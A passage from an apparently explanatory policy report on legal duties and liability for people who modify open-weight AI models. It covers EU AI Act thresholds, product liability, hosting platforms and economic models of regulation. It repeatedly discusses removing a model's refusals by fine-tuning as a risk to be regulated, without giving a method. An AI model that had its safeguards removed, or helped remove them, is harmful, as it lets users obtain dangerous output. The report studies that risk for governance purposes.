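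| Abilities of the modified model | a marked improvement on benchmarks | nobody knows the result until the work is done |
| Release of the modified model | open-ended use | misses risks from other kinds of release |
| Original model | trained with more than a fixed amount of compute | ignores what the modifier did |
| Original developer's policy | allows extensive fine-tuning | encourages developers to restrict everyone |

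They therefore suggest combining several criteria in a series of questions:

1. Do the rules already cover the original model? If not, the modifier has no duties.
2. Did the modifier significantly alter its safeguards, intentionally or knowingly? If so, the duties apply.
3. If not, does the modifier have another reason to believe that the risk may now be unacceptable? Reasons could include a warning from the developer, much better performance on tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute.

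A modifier with duties would register and then show either that the risk hasn't risen to an unacceptable level or that new measures control it.

Change 1, the removal of Model A's refusals, meets the second condition even though it falls below every compute threshold in existing law. For the third question, Williams and colleagues suggest that the compute figure might start at 10% of the threshold that brings an original model under the rules. If that threshold were 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure would be 10²⁵ FLOP, which Change 3 would exceed and Change 2 would not.

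The word "knowingly" leaves a gap. If a company's harmless fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals, the company has no duty under the second question until it finds out, which gives it a reason not to check. Requiring a short refusal test before publication would fix this with little effort.

Williams and colleagues also mention a possible exemption for modifiers if the original developer has shown that the model can't pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards. A convincing worst-case test, like the one OpenAI attempted for gpt-oss, could then exempt everyone who later removed that model's refusals, so one expensive test by the developer would replace many small ones by modifiers.

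### Lessons from medicines, aircraft and chemicals

Williams and colleagues look for ideas in several other industries that also have to control what happens to a product after its first maker sells it.

A company that wants to sell a generic medicine must show that the medicine is equivalent to the original. In the United States, for example, it needs the same active ingredient, form and strength. In the EU and UK, manufacturers can make minor changes to an approved medicine by notifying the regulator, but need approval first for major ones. A law could similarly require a modified model to match the original on safety tests. But a regulator can inspect a drug factory and stop production, whereas once someone has modified a model, other people can copy it without a factory.

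Anyone who modifies a certified aircraft design needs a supplemental certificate, which covers the effect on the whole aircraft as well as the new part. This principle is useful for LoRA add-ons because they work only in combination with the original model. However, the new part must be fitted to each aircraft, and the authorities can ground those aircraft if it proves dangerous. They have no way to stop people from running copies of a modified model on private computers.

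EU rules require sellers of certain chemicals that can be used to make explosives to check that buyers have a legitimate purpose and to report suspicious or unusually large purchases. A developer could vet people in a similar way before giving them early access to weights, but once the weights are public, it can no longer check who gets them. Even during early access, one approved recipient could give copies to any number of people and still keep its own.

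Food rules suit modified models better. American makers of food additives must give directions for safe use, and EU food businesses must record who supplied them and whom they supplied. People who modify models could likewise record which model they started from and what they changed, which would help investigators after an accident. But food businesses use these records partly to recall contaminated products, and nobody can recall a downloaded model. People who modify models anonymously also wouldn't keep the records.

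### The gap below the EU threshold

In the EU, someone who modifies a model using less than one-third of the compute used to train the original normally doesn't become a provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that neither the AI Act nor the European Commission's guidelines specify who must then keep the modified model compliant. The law firm infers that the original provider remains responsible, even for changes someone else made.

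This result is strange for open weights because Model A's developer could have to document a modification it has never heard of. Fine-tuning on new data can give a model different biases and risks, which its documentation should reflect, but the Act doesn't require modifiers to tell the original provider what they did. If Model A's developer doesn't document the modification, perhaps nobody will.

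Orrick mentions one exception, for a modifier who markets the model under its own name or trademark. Hacker and Holweg reach a similar conclusion by analogy with the rules for high-risk systems. In their example, Prompt Company would become a provider by offering "PromptCompany-GPT", but could avoid this by calling the same model "UnicornGPT". This rule may be fair to companies that trade on their reputation, but it doesn't help when someone uploads a modified model anonymously.

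Companies can fill some of the gap by contract. Orrick suggests that providers require customers to report modifications, allow audits, supply documentation and cover any resulting fines. Such terms are harder to include in an open-source release, because the Act's exemptions for open-source models apply only if the license lets people freely use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission allows reasonable safety terms that restrict dangerous uses, but hasn't defined which terms qualify. A ban on weapons work seems more likely to qualify than a duty to report every change.

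*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that traditional open-source licenses can't restrict particular fields of use. Some, such as the GPL, also forbid people to add restrictions when they pass on a modified version. Developers have therefore written special licenses for open-weight models. These may influence businesses with something to lose, but criminals can ignore them.

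A law could close the gap without treating every modifier as a full provider. The AI Act's preamble suggests limiting a modifier's obligations to the modification, for instance by adding details of the new training data to the existing documentation. Hacker and Holweg propose two levels of duty. Someone who substantially modifies a model would have to assess the modification's risks before release, in proportion to the change. Someone who makes a minor modification would only have to think through its likely consequences and document it.

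### Liability after harm

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products, and now explicitly covers software, including AI. Member states have until December 2026 to put it into national law. Hacker and Holweg explain that anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and makes it available on the market also counts as a manufacturer. That person is liable only for defects in the part they changed.

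They argue that "substantial" should have the same meaning here as in the AI Act, so that every new provider is also a new manufacturer. Under their test, which considers risk as well as compute, someone who removed refusals by altering the weights would normally be both. But if a court gave the word the same meaning in both laws and read the Commission's one-third criterion strictly, the person who made Change 1 would be neither. Using one definition for both laws is tidy, but any gap in that definition would then affect both.

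The directive covers death, injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data. It does not cover defamation, discrimination or a cyberattack that only costs a company money. It also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, an exemption that would probably protect a hobbyist who gave away a modified model.

National tort law covers many of the remaining harms, but victims usually have to prove fault. In a 2013 case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for defamatory search suggestions if it failed to act once it knew about them. Hacker and Holweg expect courts to apply the same principle to people who modify generative models or offer them to the public. A company running such a model could block the harmful output after a complaint, but someone who had only published the weights could not.

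Hacker and Holweg propose dividing liability by running the same tests on the original and modified models. If only the modified model produces the harmful output, the modifier is liable. If the original also produces it in a statistically significant number of cases, the original's provider is liable, though the provider and modifier may share liability if the modification made the problem worse. Open weights make this comparison unusually easy because the original file remains available to everyone. Hacker and Holweg also propose a voluntary repository of original versions for models in general. A new law could then presume that a provider was at fault if it hadn't deposited its original model.

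The comparison gives a questionable answer for Change 1. It puts all the blame on the modifier, because Model A refuses a harmful request that the modified version answers. But the modifier added no knowledge, and Model A's developer could easily have predicted that someone would remove the refusals. In a 1995 product law case that Hacker and Holweg cite, an Ohio court wrote that failing to design a product against a foreseeable misuse can be a design defect. A fairer comparison would also test whether Model A already had the ability to answer the requests it refused. If it did, a court could ask whether the developer had looked for that ability before release and how the developer responded to the result.

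### Hosting platforms

Hugging Face and similar sites are easier to find than most of those who modify models, and they can remove files. Tse and colleagues regard distribution platforms and the companies that deploy models as the main points of control left after a model's release. Hacker and Holweg would give hosting services duties like those the EU's Digital Services Act places on online platforms, including some moderation, public reporting and a way for users to flag harmful models.

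Voluntary moderation of image and video generators can fall far short. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) describes a search of Hugging Face and Civitai, another model-sharing site, for terms associated with sexual images of children or of people who hadn't consented. The search returned more than 29,000 models. Matching a search term doesn't prove what a model is for, but the study also identifies models that broke Hugging Face's content policy.

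Removing a model from one site may not remove it from others. *Monet* (2026), a study of image models tailored for harmful services, traces 3,820 archived model files to 942 repositories on Hugging Face. Most repositories lacked a meaningful description, and Hugging Face relies heavily on reports from users, so such files can easily escape notice. Some developers also disguise the keywords that moderators search for. Only 424 accounts had uploaded all these files, so a platform that investigated accounts as well as individual files might remove many files at once, although the uploaders could return under new names.

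Rules could reasonably require platforms to ask uploaders which model they started from and whether they altered its safeguards. For important models, a platform could check the first answer by comparing weights. Tse and colleagues note that re-uploaded versions often lose the original's restrictions on use, and a platform could restore these once it knew which model was the original. Requiring platforms to guarantee the safety of every model they host would be a mistake, because they would probably delete any model they couldn't afford to test.

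Companies that run modified models for customers have much the same controls as a closed model's developer, so they should have similar duties. These duties matter most for models like Kimi K3, which few people can run at home.

### Small developers, researchers and developers abroad

New duties could hurt small companies most, because compliance takes a larger share of their budgets. Williams and colleagues add that if thousands of modifiers had to write safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough), there might not be enough experts to write or check them properly. Hacker and Holweg would let small firms use document templates and a simpler risk assessment. They would not reduce small firms' liability, which seems right, because a victim's injuries don't depend on the size of the company that caused them.

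Researchers often remove a model's safeguards to study what it can do, and under the questions proposed by Williams and colleagues, they would then have to register. The second duty, controlling the risk, is easier to meet, because keeping the model in a restricted environment can count. It would be simpler to apply the duties only when someone publishes a modified model or offers it to others, so that a university could experiment freely on its own machines.

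Developers abroad are the hardest case because a national law can't easily punish them, and strict rules might persuade domestic developers to move. The EU can still regulate foreign companies that sell in its market, and any government can regulate the platforms and businesses within its borders. Chinese institutions are also considering the problem. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work at Z.ai, write that modifiers, hosts and deployers each need their own safety processes, and they call responsibility for harmful modification an open question. They also report that a Chinese national standards committee wants model providers and open-source communities to write shared rules and tell users about their security responsibilities.

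None of this would stop an anonymous modifier in an uncooperative country. Only a duty that the original developer must meet before release would help against that person, and only if some regulator can enforce it against the developer.

### How duties change what developers do

Regulating modifiers alone can make models less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, show this with a simple game. A developer brings a model to safety level S₀, and a company that adapts it then raises this to S₁. Safer models earn more, and the two companies share the revenue. If they share it equally, their payoffs in the simplest version are

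developer: S₁/2 − S₀²

modifier: S₁/2 − (S₁ − S₀)².

The squared terms are the costs of making the model safer. The table works out three cases, using minimum safety levels from the paper.

| Rule | S₀ | S₁ | Developer's payoff | Modifier's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Minimum of 0.49 for the modifier | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Minimum of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the modifier | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

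If a rule sets a minimum safety level for the modifier only, the developer stops spending on safety because it knows the modifier will have to make up the difference. The final model is then slightly less safe than it would have been without any rule. If the rule sets suitable minimums for both companies, the model is safer and both earn more, because each can rely on the other to do its part.

In the game, companies share revenue and never reduce a model's safety. It fits a hospital software firm adapting a commercial model much better than someone removing Model A's refusals without pay. Still, it gives lawmakers a reason not to move all the duties to modifiers, since the developer might respond by doing less safety work.

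Penalties can also change whether a developer publishes its weights at all. Qiu, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation*, study a rule that favors openness, as the EU does by exempting open-source models from some documentation. A developer pays a penalty p unless its model reaches a required degree of openness h, on a scale from 0 to 1. It keeps the model closed if

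p < h × [a₀ + (s − e − c) × a₁].

Here a₀ and a₁ are the model's performance before and after someone adapts it. Per unit of performance, s is the developer's share of the revenue from a closed model, e is the reputational benefit of an open one, and c is the cost of running the model.

Suppose h = 0.2, s = 0.8, e = 0.15 and c = 0.01, and ignore any improvement by the modifier. The developer of a model with performance 1 opens it once the penalty reaches about 0.33. For a model with performance 5, the penalty has to reach 1.64. With a penalty of 1, the weaker model's developer would therefore open it, while the stronger model's developer would pay the penalty and keep the model closed. If the required openness rose to 0.8, the weaker model's developer would lose money whether the model was open or closed, and so would withdraw it.

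Qiu and colleagues don't include safety risks. A duty to answer for modified versions would push the other way, because it would fall on developers who publish. If its expected cost is q, the developer stays closed when

p < h × [a₀ + (s − e − c) × a₁] + q.

In the example with h = 0.2 and a penalty of 1, the weaker model's developer would still publish if q were below about 0.46. If q were higher, the developer would withdraw the model, because keeping it closed would also lose money. A government that penalized closed models and made developers answer for open ones could therefore end up with neither an open model nor a closed one.

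The government may want to discourage publication of a dangerous model. But if the model is harmless, the size of q matters a great deal, and so does whether the developer can estimate it. A developer can find out what it costs to test Model A against a modifier with $1 million, but it can't estimate the cost of unlimited liability for everything strangers might do with the weights. A cautious company might keep even a safe model closed to avoid that liability.
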